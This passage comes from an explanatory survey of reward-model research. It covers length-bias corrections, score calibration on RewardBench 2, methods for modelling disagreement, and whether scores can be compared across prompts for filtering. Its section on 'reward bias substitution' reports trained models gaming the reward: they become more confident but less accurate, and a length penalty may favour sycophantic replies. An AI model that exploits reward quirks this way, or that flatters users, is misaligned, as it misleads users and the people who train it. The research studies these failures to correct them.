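Huang and colleagues correct the scores after the reward model has produced them. They assume that each score is the sum of true quality and a bonus that depends only on length:

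$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\text{length of } y)$$

They also assume that the bonus changes gradually with length, and that long and short responses are equally good on average. Any trend in the scores must then come from the bonus, and they estimate it by local regression:

1. Score a large batch of responses and record the length of each in characters.
2. For each length, take the responses closest to it in length, such as a third of the batch. Fit a straight line to their scores, giving more weight to the closest ones. The line's value at that length is the typical score for a response of that length.
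3. Repeat the fit with less weight on responses whose scores are far from the line, so that a few unusual scores don't distort it.
4. Subtract the typical score from each response's own score.

Suppose the correct explanation of the moon illusion has 300 characters and scores 1.7, while a padded version of the incorrect one has 1,500 characters and scores 2.1. If typical scores at those lengths are 0.4 and 1.3, subtracting them gives corrected scores of 1.3 and 0.8, and the correct explanation now ranks first.

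The correction needs no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor. Across the 33 reward models, it cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.293 to 0.023. A flat penalty of 0.001 points per character reduced it to 0.209, partly because reward models use different scales, so the same penalty can be too weak for one and too strong for another. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 2.9 points with local regression alone and by 3.1 when Huang and colleagues applied the flat penalty before local regression. Local regression made five models slightly worse.

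The corrected scores were also better for training. Huang and colleagues had reward models score five responses to each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback instructions, then paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each instruction for DPO. Correcting the scores raised the win rate on the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B and 7 for Gemma 2 9B.

The method's weakness is that it assumes quality doesn't depend on length. Where longer answers are better, it subtracts part of the score that reflects their quality along with the bias.

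### Correct on average, wrong within a prompt

Lamparth and colleagues found another weakness when they retested the method on five reward models, four of them recent. They generated 64 responses per prompt and had each reward model pick the best. On AlpacaEval prompts, the correction reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses pooled together. But the average correlation within individual prompts, which is where the model chooses between responses, rose slightly from 0.103 to 0.116. One Skywork model went from a mild preference for longer responses (0.065) to a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.138). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correction left all five models favouring longer solutions, and the share of one model's choices that were correct fell from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

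Prompt offsets could explain both results. Suppose a reward model's scores don't depend on length within each prompt but are higher for essays than for short factual answers. The pooled scores then rise with length, and subtracting the trend penalises the longer response to every prompt. In mathematics, harder problems may have longer solutions and lower scores, so the trend would slope downwards and subtracting it would reward length.

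The correction had little effect on quality in most cases. On AlpacaEval, the corrected choices won between 48.2 and 51.2 percent of comparisons with the uncorrected ones. The recent models already had little length bias, so there was less to gain from correcting it than in 2024.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) corrects the reward model's internal vector instead of its scores. Its method finds the direction in which the vectors for long and short responses to the same prompt differ, then removes the component along that direction. In an older reward model, this reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067. Lamparth and colleagues, including Fein, who is also an author of *One Bias After Another*, retested the method on five models. It brought the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts closer to zero for all five and improved the choices of four, but the fifth model's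 choices won only 46.2 percent of comparisons.

### Suppressing one bias can strengthen another

A length correction can succeed in making responses shorter and still have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on UltraFeedback prompts, with a Skywork reward model and a penalty for each token. They ran each setting four times and tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on TriviaQA, where the models had to write an answer and state their confidence in it.

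| Penalty per 100 tokens | None | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 61% | 61% | 62% |

With the larger penalty, the model became more confident but was wrong more often, and its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right. These changes didn't occur without the penalty, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause them. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When training can no longer raise the score through length, it raises it through another feature that the reward model scores highly.

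Confidence is a plausible substitute because reward models tend to give higher scores to confident responses, and expressing doubt takes extra words, which the penalty discourages. But the researchers didn't measure whether the trained model's reward depended more on confidence than before. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so something else may have contributed to the errors. Accuracy also varied a lot across the four runs with the larger penalty, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 29 to 52 percent. The experiment used only one language model and one reward model.

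Their mathematical argument is more general. Take a simple case in which length, some other feature and true quality each have a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model gives one point for each unit of length. If ρ is the correlation between length and the other feature in the original model's responses, removing the length bonus changes the average of that feature in the trained model by

$$\Delta = -\frac{\rho}{\beta}$$

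where β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, as in DPO. If the model's shorter responses tend to be more confident, ρ is negative and confidence goes up. The same formula applies to quality, so removing the bonus helps if the model's longer responses tend to be worse and does harm if they tend to be better.

A benchmark made of other models' responses doesn't contain the correlations that matter, which are those in the responses of the model being trained. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select responses or briefly train a model, then measuring quality, length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting responses. None of the 30 published bias corrections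 they reviewed came with enough of these measurements to rule out a substitution.

Sycophantic responses can be shorter than others. Eight models wrote 14,375 responses to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. The responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic responses.

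## RewardBench 2: does the size of a score gap mean what it says?

A reward model with no length bias can still have score gaps that are too wide or too narrow, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. RewardBench 2 mainly tests accuracy, but researchers have used its sets of four responses to check whether the gaps match how often a reward model is right.

### Six categories of prompts

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70 percent came from real chatbot users and were previously unpublished, so reward models are unlikely to have trained on them.

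| Category | Prompts | How the right response is identified |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agree on which responses are accurate |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | A program checks a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among answers, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Written criteria for when to refuse, then a manual check |
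| Focus | 495 | The wrong responses answer a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Manual check; several responses are right |

Every prompt outside Ties has one right response and three wrong ones. In Malik and colleagues' published results, the best model, an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, averaged 84.1 percent. It scored 98.4 on Focus but 66.3 on Precise Instruction Following.

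Ties is the only category in which the size of the gaps between scores counts. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, a question with seven right answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the differences among the right ones. Suppose "red" scores 3.0, "green" 2.2 and "pink" 1.9. The order is correct, but the reward model fails the second requirement because the gap between red and green is 0.8, while the gap between green and pink is only 0.3.

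### Turning four scores into probabilities

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested calibration on the other five categories. They used the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to more than two responses. The probability that response *i* is the best of four is

$$P(i \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

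The paper's appendix prints this formula without the exponentials, presumably by mistake, since many reward models give negative scores. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1. They add up to 12.11, so the first response has a probability of 7.39/12.11, or 61 percent.

| Score | Probability | Probability if every score doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 85% |
| 1 | 22% | 12% |
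| 0 | 8% | 2% |
| 0 | 8% | 2% |

Doubling the scores doesn't change the ranking, so accuracy on RewardBench 2 stays the same. But the original scores imply that the first response is wrong about 39 percent of the time, while the doubled scores imply about 15 percent, and at most one of these rates can be correct.

### Expected calibration error

To compute the expected calibration error, Thies and colleagues pooled the predictions for all responses and sorted them into ten bins, from 0–10 percent to 90–100 percent. They then compared the average prediction in each bin with the share of its responses that were right:

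$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{10} \frac{n_b}{n}\, \lvert \text{freq}_b - \text{conf}_b \rvert$$

Here *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of predictions in bin *b*, *n* is the total number of predictions, freq<sub>b</sub> is the share of predictions in bin *b* that were right, and conf<sub>b</sub> is the average predicted probability in that bin.

Suppose a reward model gives the four responses to each of 100 prompts scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. The top-scoring response is right on 70 prompts, the second on 18, and one of the other two on 12.

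| Predicted probability | Predictions | Share right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 100 | 70% | 9 points |
| 22% | 100 | 18% | 4 points |
| 8% | 200 | 6% | 2 points |

Weighting each difference by its share of the 400 predictions gives an error of 0.045. Doubling all the scores raises the error to 0.077, while accuracy stays at 70 percent. This reward model was slightly underconfident before the doubling and is overconfident after it.

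A reward model can have a low error without being useful. One that gives all four responses the same score predicts 25 percent for each, and exactly a quarter of the responses are right, so its error is 0. The Brier score avoids this problem by averaging the squared difference between each predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. The uninformative model gets a Brier score of 0.19, and the one in the table gets 0.12, where lower is better.

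### Accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated

Thies and colleagues evaluated the Bradley–Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. More accurate models were usually, but not always, better calibrated, so a developer can't infer calibration from the leaderboard score alone.

Some of this correlation is probably arithmetic, because calibration error is just another measure of accuracy among very overconfident models. If a reward model's score gaps are so wide that it gives its top choice a probability of nearly 100 percent, its calibration error is half its error rate, which is 0.15 at 70 percent accuracy and 0.08 at 84 percent.

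The correlation was strongest for accuracy on Focus and Safety and weakest for Math and Precise Instruction Following. Thies and colleagues suggest that a response can be partly on topic or partly safe, so confidence can vary with quality, whereas one small slip makes a mathematical answer wrong. The number of prompts may also matter, because larger categories have more influence on the calibration error. Focus and Safety supply 54 percent of the pooled predictions, while Math and Precise Instruction Following supply only 19 percent.

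### Calibration to divided opinion

RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model is appropriately confident about which response is correct. But a preference probability can also describe a divided population, as in the earlier example where 73 percent of people prefer the short explanation of the moon illusion even though the detailed one isn't wrong. A reward model that always picked the correct response on RewardBench 2 with near certainty would have almost no calibration error there, but it might be just as certain about which explanation people prefer.

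Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, define a standard for divided opinion. They use a group of reward models, each of which votes for the response it scores higher. If *p*\* is the share of annotators who prefer response A and *p̂* is the weighted share of reward models that do, the group is ε-pairwise calibrated when

$$E\left[(\hat p - p^*)^2\right] \le \varepsilon$$

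on average over prompts and pairs of responses. If 70 percent of annotators prefer A, a single reward model can only vote 100 or 0 percent, so its squared error is at least 0.09. Three equally weighted models that split two to one predict 67 percent, with an error of about 0.001.

Halpern and colleagues prove that the number of reward models needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε. The intuition comes from polling. A random poll of *k* people has an average squared error of at most 1/(4*k*), so 25 people are enough for an error of 0.01, however large the population. They also prove that removing the reward models that disagree most with the population reduces calibration only slightly. Finding a perfectly calibrated group is computationally intractable in general, so they build an approximately calibrated group one model at a time. They train the first reward model to predict the share of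 votes for each response, and each later one to correct the remaining error.

Halpern and colleagues trained groups of up to eight reward models on four datasets, including HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, which has about four human judgments per pair. With only two to four models, the groups had a lower calibration error than any single model could achieve by voting. The single-model baseline was generous in assuming that the model knew the majority preference for every test pair, but it ignored the size of the model's score gap. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can express a 70 percent preference with a gap of 0.85, so the result doesn't show that a group is better than one model with well-calibrated gaps. They look only at the order of the scores because they expect it to have the most influence on a language model trained with the scores.

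### Rescaling the scores

The simplest way to improve calibration is to divide every score by the same number *T*, called the temperature:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{T}\right)$$

A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident. The developer picks the *T* that gives the lowest average loss on pairs left out of training. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), for example, fits a temperature for each scorer on 11,026 pairs and tests it on 11,535 others. In the earlier example with 100 prompts, a temperature of 0.77 reduces the calibration error from 0.045 to about 0.008.

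Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, groups scores into ranges and replaces each score with the success rate observed in its range, with the constraint that higher scores never map to lower rates. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes it for process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. It can correct scores that are overconfident in one range and underconfident in another, but it gives tied scores to all responses in the same range.

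Like the conversions for LLM judges' ratings, neither method helps if the error depends on the prompt.

### Learning from graded preferences

Training can also use the strength of each preference. The margin and scaled losses described earlier do this with numbers the developer chooses by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences* instead uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories, to learn these numbers from the data.

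The method places thresholds on the score gap to separate "slightly better", "better" and "much better". Suppose they are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative thresholds for when the other response wins. If the gap is *s*, the probability that an annotator says "better" is

$$P(\text{better}) = \sigma(3 - s) - \sigma(1.5 - s)$$

At a gap of 2, this is 35 percent. "Much better" has a probability of 27 percent and "slightly better" 20 percent. The remaining 18 percent covers a tie or a preference for the other response. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's grade.

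Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss can increase when a score gap becomes too wide. For a pair graded "slightly better", the loss is 1.41 at a gap of 1 and 3.07 at a gap of 4. If the reward model places every training pair between the right thresholds, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by an ever larger constant keeps lowering the loss. The researchers therefore added a penalty for large thresholds.

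They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested each on RewardBench and RM-Bench. The version with symmetric thresholds had the highest average accuracy in 7 of the 12 comparisons. With Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, it scored 84.3 percent on RewardBench, compared with 80.2 for the margin loss and 75.7 for the scaled loss. With Zephyr-7B, it scored 76.8, compared with 80.7 for a method that converts grades into fixed probabilities.

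On RewardBench, the ordinal Llama model made fewer errors than a plain Bradley–Terry model (282 versus 433), and its average score gap on those errors was smaller (0.50 versus 3.83). The paper interprets the smaller gaps as better calibration, but the two models may simply use different scales. Dividing the Bradley–Terry model's scores by 7.6 would also reduce its average gap to about 0.50, without correcting any errors.

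Predicting the annotators' grades is a better test because it doesn't depend on the scale. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7 percent of the time and came within one grade 72.5 percent of the time. The researchers also fitted thresholds to already trained reward models. The best of these got 16.1 percent exactly right, and the one trained with the scaled loss got only 10.9 percent. Guessing at random among the seven grades would be right 14 percent of the time, so the threshold fitting may have worked badly. The comparison therefore probably overstates the benefit of learning the thresholds during training.

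Many datasets have no grades. *ResponseRank* (2025) can infer the strength of a preference from how long the annotator took to choose, since people usually decide faster when one response is clearly better. It compares times only within a group, such as one annotator's decisions, because some people are slower than others.

### Predicting a spread as well as a score

Score gaps don't reliably show whether people disagree, as *Diverging Preferences* found for HelpSteer2. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, try to represent disagreement separately by predicting an average score *r* and a standard deviation *s* for each response. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

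$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

If responses A and B have average scores of 2 and 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, A has a 76 percent chance of winning. The chance is the same if the averages are 4 and 2 and the standard deviations are 2. Preference pairs can't determine which set of values is right. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and it arises because multiplying every average and standard deviation by the same positive number, or adding a constant to every average, leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

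Fang and colleagues solve it with anchor labels, which mark each response as bad, normal or good. These correspond to two fixed thresholds, τ<sub>1</sub> and τ<sub>2</sub>, on the score scale. Let *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> be the normal-distribution values for the chances of exceeding each threshold. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s z_1$$

If the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84 percent chance of exceeding −1 and a 16 percent chance of exceeding 1, its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 69 and 31 percent, the average is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

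The training loss has two parts. The first compares the predicted preference with the share of annotators who chose each response. The second, which has an adjustable weight, compares the predicted probabilities of bad, normal and good with the anchor label. The preference datasets had no anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues got them from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 models acting as judges.

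These are the results for a three-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer3. PPE-P is a test set of human preferences.

| Training method | RewardBench accuracy | RewardBench Brier score | PPE-P accuracy | PPE-P Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 77.7% | 0.178 | 60.3% | 0.285 |
| Bradley–Terry, vote shares | 79.4% | 0.169 | 60.9% | 0.267 |
| Average and spread, no anchors | 78.7% | 0.168 | 60.3% | 0.264 |
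| Average and spread, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 83.8% | 0.141 | 61.4% | 0.246 |

Training on vote shares instead of majority labels improved calibration, and predicting a spread without anchors added almost nothing. Adding anchors helped more, but after training on MultiPref, the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors had a slightly worse Brier score on PPE-P (0.239) than Bradley–Terry with vote shares (0.236). Predicting 50 percent for every pair gives a Brier score of 0.25, so even the best model's probabilities on PPE-P were barely informative.

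The anchor labels also contain quality judgments from stronger models, which the other methods didn't receive. With MultiPref, Skywork anchors raised RewardBench accuracy from 73.2 to 82.1 percent. Better estimates of disagreement seem unlikely to explain such a large gain, so the model may have mostly learned to reproduce Skywork's quality judgments. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same anchor labels would have been a useful comparison.

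### Predicting a probability for every rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a probability for each rating on a fixed scale, much like reading an LLM judge's token probabilities. Unlike an average and a spread, these probabilities can have two peaks, one for each side of a divided population. The model's training maximises the probability that the chosen response has the higher rating:

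$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \sum_{s} p_{\text{chosen}}(s) \sum_{t < s} p_{\text{rejected}}(t)$$

Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 3. The chosen response has probabilities of 10, 30 and 60 percent for ratings of 1, 2 and 3, and the rejected one has 50, 40 and 10 percent. The chosen response then has a 69 percent chance of being rated higher than the rejected one, a 23 percent chance of a tie and an 8 percent chance of being rated lower. The loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37.

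The loss keeps falling as the model shifts the chosen response's probabilities towards the top rating and the rejected response's towards the bottom, even if both responses are good. The researchers therefore added labels of good, normal or bad to some of the data, and each label restricts a response to part of the scale. The labels serve much the same purpose as Fang and colleagues' anchors.

Adding these labels raised the 32-billion-parameter version's average accuracy on three tests from 68.5 to 68.9 percent, but lowered its RewardBench accuracy from 91.3 to 88.9 percent. GPT-4o averaged 66.2 percent on the same three tests. These figures measure ranking, so they don't show whether a predicted 69 percent chance of winning is correct.

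### Does better calibration improve the trained model?

There is little evidence so far that the size of a score gap is accurate. When a developer picks the best of several responses, only the ranking matters. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses per prompt, and the quality of the choices correlated strongly (0.87) with the models' accuracy on RewardBench 2.

In reinforcement learning, the size of the scores can matter too. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the drift penalty β, which developers adjust anyway, so they can correct for scores that are all too large or too small by the same factor. Gaps that are too wide for one kind of prompt and too narrow for another are harder to fix.

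Accuracy was also a poor guide to the results of reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 reward models, and those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced similarly good results. Some higher-scoring reward models did worse because they came from a different base model or had trained on different prompts. Thies and colleagues leave the effect of calibration on trained models to future work, and *Beyond Binary Preferences* didn't train any language models with its scores.

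Fang and colleagues did, using a one-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraRM as the measure of true quality. Training with their anchored reward models stayed stable, while quality soon fell with the unanchored version and with a Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels. Deducting more points for a wide predicted spread led to better choices among several responses. But the anchored models also ranked responses more accurately, so the improvement in training may not be due to calibration.

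Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested the question more directly in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. Their company, FuturixAI, had built a 26-billion-parameter model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. After calibrating it on 1,024 labelled mathematics responses from other models, they used its probabilities as rewards to train Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for rewards based on the correct answers. Random rewards raised it by only 0.65 points.

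Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained Qwen with an ordinary LLM judge built on the same base model and calibrated the same way. On the responses Qwen wrote during training, the judge's calibration error was 0.141, compared with 0.074 for FuturixAI's model. Yet they found only partial support for their prediction that the better-calibrated reward would produce a better model. FuturixAI's model also ranked answers more accurately, so even a clear advantage would not have shown that calibration was the cause.

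Calibration also got worse on difficult problems. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on 1,758 problems that Qwen usually failed, the reward model assigned Qwen's answers an average 28 percent chance of being correct, but only 17 percent were correct.

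## Poolwise: can scores be compared between prompts?

A reward model with well-calibrated gaps can still be a poor filter if its scores aren't comparable between prompts. Suppose a dataset has two answers to the moon question and two poems written for another prompt, and a developer wants to keep the best two of the four.

| Response | Human rating | Score | Score after adding 2 to the poem prompt |
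|---|---|---|---|
| Correct moon explanation | 4 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Incorrect moon explanation | 1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Better poem | 3 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Worse poem | 2 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

With the first set of scores, the filter keeps the correct explanation and the better poem, whose ratings average 3.5. With the second set, it keeps both poems, and the average falls to 2.5. The prompt offset doesn't change the ranking within each prompt, so pairwise accuracy is 100 percent for both sets.

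An offset can also help. If both poems were better than either explanation, adding 2 to the poems' scores would have improved the selection. The effect depends on whether the levels that reward models produce follow real differences in quality.

### Measuring what a filter keeps

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) propose a direct test in *Poolwise* of whether scores can be compared between prompts. They score a pool of responses to many prompts, keep the 30 percent with the highest scores, and average the human ratings of those. They report pairwise accuracy within prompts separately.

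The main pool has 1,512 responses from HelpSteer, NVIDIA's first dataset, with four responses to each of 378 prompts. The filter keeps 454 responses. One person rated each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Choosing 454 responses at random gives an average rating of 2.83, and choosing the highest-rated ones gives 3.73. Six open reward models with seven or eight billion parameters selected responses with average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, about halfway between the two.

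### Correct, permuted and omitted prompt means

Regression on ratings trains a reward model on both the gaps and the level. For *n* responses to one prompt, let *r*<sub>j</sub> be the score of response *j*, *h*<sub>j</sub> its human rating and *e*<sub>j</sub> = *r*<sub>j</sub> − *h*<sub>j</sub> the error. The loss then splits into two terms:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_j e_j^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2$$

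The first term depends only on the gaps between responses. The second compares the prompt's average score with its average rating.

Suppose the moon responses have ratings of 4 and 1 but scores of 5 and 2. The gap is right, so the first term is 0. The average score is 3.5 and the average rating is 2.5, so the second term is 1. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained reward models with three versions of this loss:

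- **Correct means:** The loss includes both terms, and is 1 in this example.
- **Permuted means:** The average ratings are shuffled between prompts. If the moon question receives an average of 3 from another prompt, the loss is (3.5 − 3)² = 0.25.
- **Omitted means:** The loss includes only the first term, and is 0.

The permuted version is a control. It also ties the scores to the rating scale, but it contains no information about which prompts have better responses.

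They trained each version on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts, using two sizes of Qwen3 model and five random seeds, and tested it on 1,123 other prompts.

| Model size | Prompt means | Average rating of kept responses | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | Correct | 3.345 | 75.3% |
| 1.7B | Permuted | 3.234 | 74.7% |
| 1.7B | Omitted | 3.226 | 76.1% |
| 0.6B | Correct | 3.297 | 73.4% |
| 0.6B | Permuted | 3.175 | 73.7% |
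| 0.6B | Omitted | 3.202 | 74.2% |

At 1.7 billion parameters, the correct version selected responses rated 0.118 points higher than the omitted version, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.072 to 0.160. Random selection from these prompts gives a rating of 2.85, so including the correct means increased the gain over that baseline by almost a third. The correct version beat both other versions with every seed and at both model sizes. Among the 1.7B models, the one with the highest pairwise accuracy was the worst filter.

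All three versions used training settings tuned earlier for ordinary regression. The permuted and omitted versions might have done somewhat better with settings tuned for them.

A second experiment compared regression with the Bradley–Terry loss by training reward models on HelpSteer2 pairs and using them to filter the pool of 1,512 responses. At 1.7B, the two models were about equally good at comparing responses to the same prompt. Their pairwise accuracies were 68.1 and 66.8 percent, and when each picked the best of four responses, the average ratings of their choices differed by 0.016 points. Neither difference was statistically clear. But when they filtered the whole pool, the regression model's selection was rated 0.180 points higher.

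### Subtracting each prompt's average score

If reward models' offsets were arbitrary, removing them should improve the filter. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried this with reference centering. They had two small language models each write six responses to every prompt, then subtracted the average score of these 12 references from each candidate's score. A constant added to every score for a prompt raises the candidates and the references equally, so the subtraction removes it.

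In the example with the poems, suppose the reference responses' scores average 0.5 for the moon question and 2.8 for the poem. The second set of scores becomes 1.2 and −0.8 for the explanations and 0.4 and −0.4 for the poems. The filter again keeps the correct explanation and the better poem.

On HelpSteer, however, centering lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six reward models.

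| Reward model | Training data | Share of selection replaced | Average rating of responses added | Average rating of responses removed | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Pairs | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Pairs | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tülu 3 | Pairs | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM | Ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
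| DPA | Ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The change is the share replaced multiplied by the difference between the two average ratings. For Skywork V2, this is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. After centering, its selection averaged 2.94, only 0.11 points better than random selection.

Subtracting only part of the reference average didn't help either. The researchers chose the fraction on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, and the best fraction was almost always zero.

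The size of the loss depends on the references. When the references were six responses from another small model, Phi-3.5-mini, the drops ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points, and the smallest was too small to distinguish from zero. Centering also mostly made selection worse on other data. On IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow instructions, it reduced the share of selected responses that passed by 6 to 11 percentage points. On news summaries, it reduced coverage of the key facts for five of the six models and barely changed it for the sixth, ArmoRM. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, also selected worse HelpSteer responses after centering.

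Centering probably does harm because the reference average reflects both an arbitrary offset and how well the reference models answer each prompt. Subtracting the average removes both, so a mediocre answer to a hard prompt can outrank a good answer to an easy one.

### Why the levels carry information

Bradley–Terry training doesn't determine the level for a prompt, yet the levels of the three reward models trained on pairs were clearly useful. The omitted-means version, which Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained on HelpSteer2 pairs with a loss that ignores levels, provides more controlled evidence of this. Centering still lowered the average rating of its selection by 0.16 points.

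A likely reason is that the same network scores every prompt. Suppose it learns from many pairs that a factual error should lower a score by 2 points. The simplest way to do this is to detect errors in each response and subtract 2 for each one. If all four responses to a new prompt contain errors, all four will get low scores, even though no comparison required that. Learning an additional, arbitrary offset for each prompt wouldn't reduce the loss.

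*Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) offers a similar explanation. Reward models are trained on many prompts with only a few responses each, which may favour using the same scale for every prompt. Some kinds of response, such as refusals, may also lose to other responses whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a common low point.

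Their experiment shows that the levels are at least systematic. Five language models each wrote 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts, and three Bradley–Terry reward models scored them. The researchers trained a linear model to predict a language model's average score on a prompt from a vector representing the prompt alone. On new prompts, the predictions explained 46 to 59 percent of the variation in average scores from one reward model and 22 to 45 percent for the other two. The predictions were usually less accurate within a single category, although one reward model's scores were easier to predict on coding prompts than overall. For a few pairs of language model and reward model, the predictions in mathematics and instruction-following were worse than guessing the category's average.

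A reward model's average score for a prompt can be predictable and still be wrong. If the model scored every poem 5 points too high, its averages would be just as easy to predict. Hasanaliyev and colleagues used the predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the best expected score for its cost. This worked well, but it doesn't show that the averages are right, because the language models are compared on the same prompt, so any offset for that prompt cancels out.

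Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared the levels with human ratings. Across HelpSteer prompts, a reward model's average score correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. When they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction, the correlation fell to between −0.03 and 0.15. The level's agreement with human ratings therefore seems to depend much more on how well the responses suit their prompt than on features, such as writing style, that are visible without the prompt.

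### Levels that vary more than human ratings

The levels are far from perfect, though. One sign of this is the share of variation in scores that lies between prompts, which is 0 percent if every prompt has the same average score and 100 percent if all responses to the same prompt get the same score.

| Dataset | Human ratings | Six main reward models |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 26% | 45–65% |
| HelpSteer2 | About 0% | 34–64% |

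Random errors in the ratings explain part of the difference on HelpSteer, because they add variation within prompts and so lower the human share. Correcting for them gives a human share between 32 and 55 percent, depending on how reliable the raters were.

Rating errors can't explain the difference on HelpSteer2, where the corrected share is still about zero. But HelpSteer2's annotators rated both responses to a prompt and then compared them, so they may have graded each response relative to the other. If so, the human ratings would omit real differences between prompts, and some of the differences in the reward models' scores could be correct. The two datasets also have different responses and raters, and the study can't separate these causes.

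Prompt length provides clearer evidence of misleading offsets. On HelpSteer2 prompts with a single user message, all 17 scorers scored responses to the longer half of the prompts lower on average than responses to the shorter half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings barely differed between the two halves. For 10 of the 17 scorers, the drop was clearly larger than any drop in the human ratings.

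Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also calculated how much the filter could improve with better levels. They kept each reward model's ranking within prompts but used the human ratings to decide how many responses to take from each prompt. This raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the rankings as well would have added only 0.04 to 0.06 points. The first figure overstates the achievable gain because it includes chance variation in the ratings as if it were real quality. Even so, most of the room for improvement seems to be in the levels.

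Fixed thresholds also transferred poorly between datasets. A threshold set to keep 30 percent of responses in one half of HelpSteer kept 26 to 35 percent in the other half, but 46 to 60 percent on HelpSteer2 for five of the six reward models. The responses that passed on HelpSteer2 still had average ratings of about 3.2 to 3.4, similar to those on HelpSteer, but more bad responses got through. With one of DPA's thresholds, the share of kept responses rated below 2 rose from 0.4 to 8 percent.

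### Learning the level from users' reactions

A reward model can learn about levels from human ratings. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the user's next message in a chatbot conversation. A language model sorted these messages into explicit rejection, correction of an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The researchers dropped the neutral ones and gave the other categories grades *y* from 1 to 4, which left about 186,000 examples.

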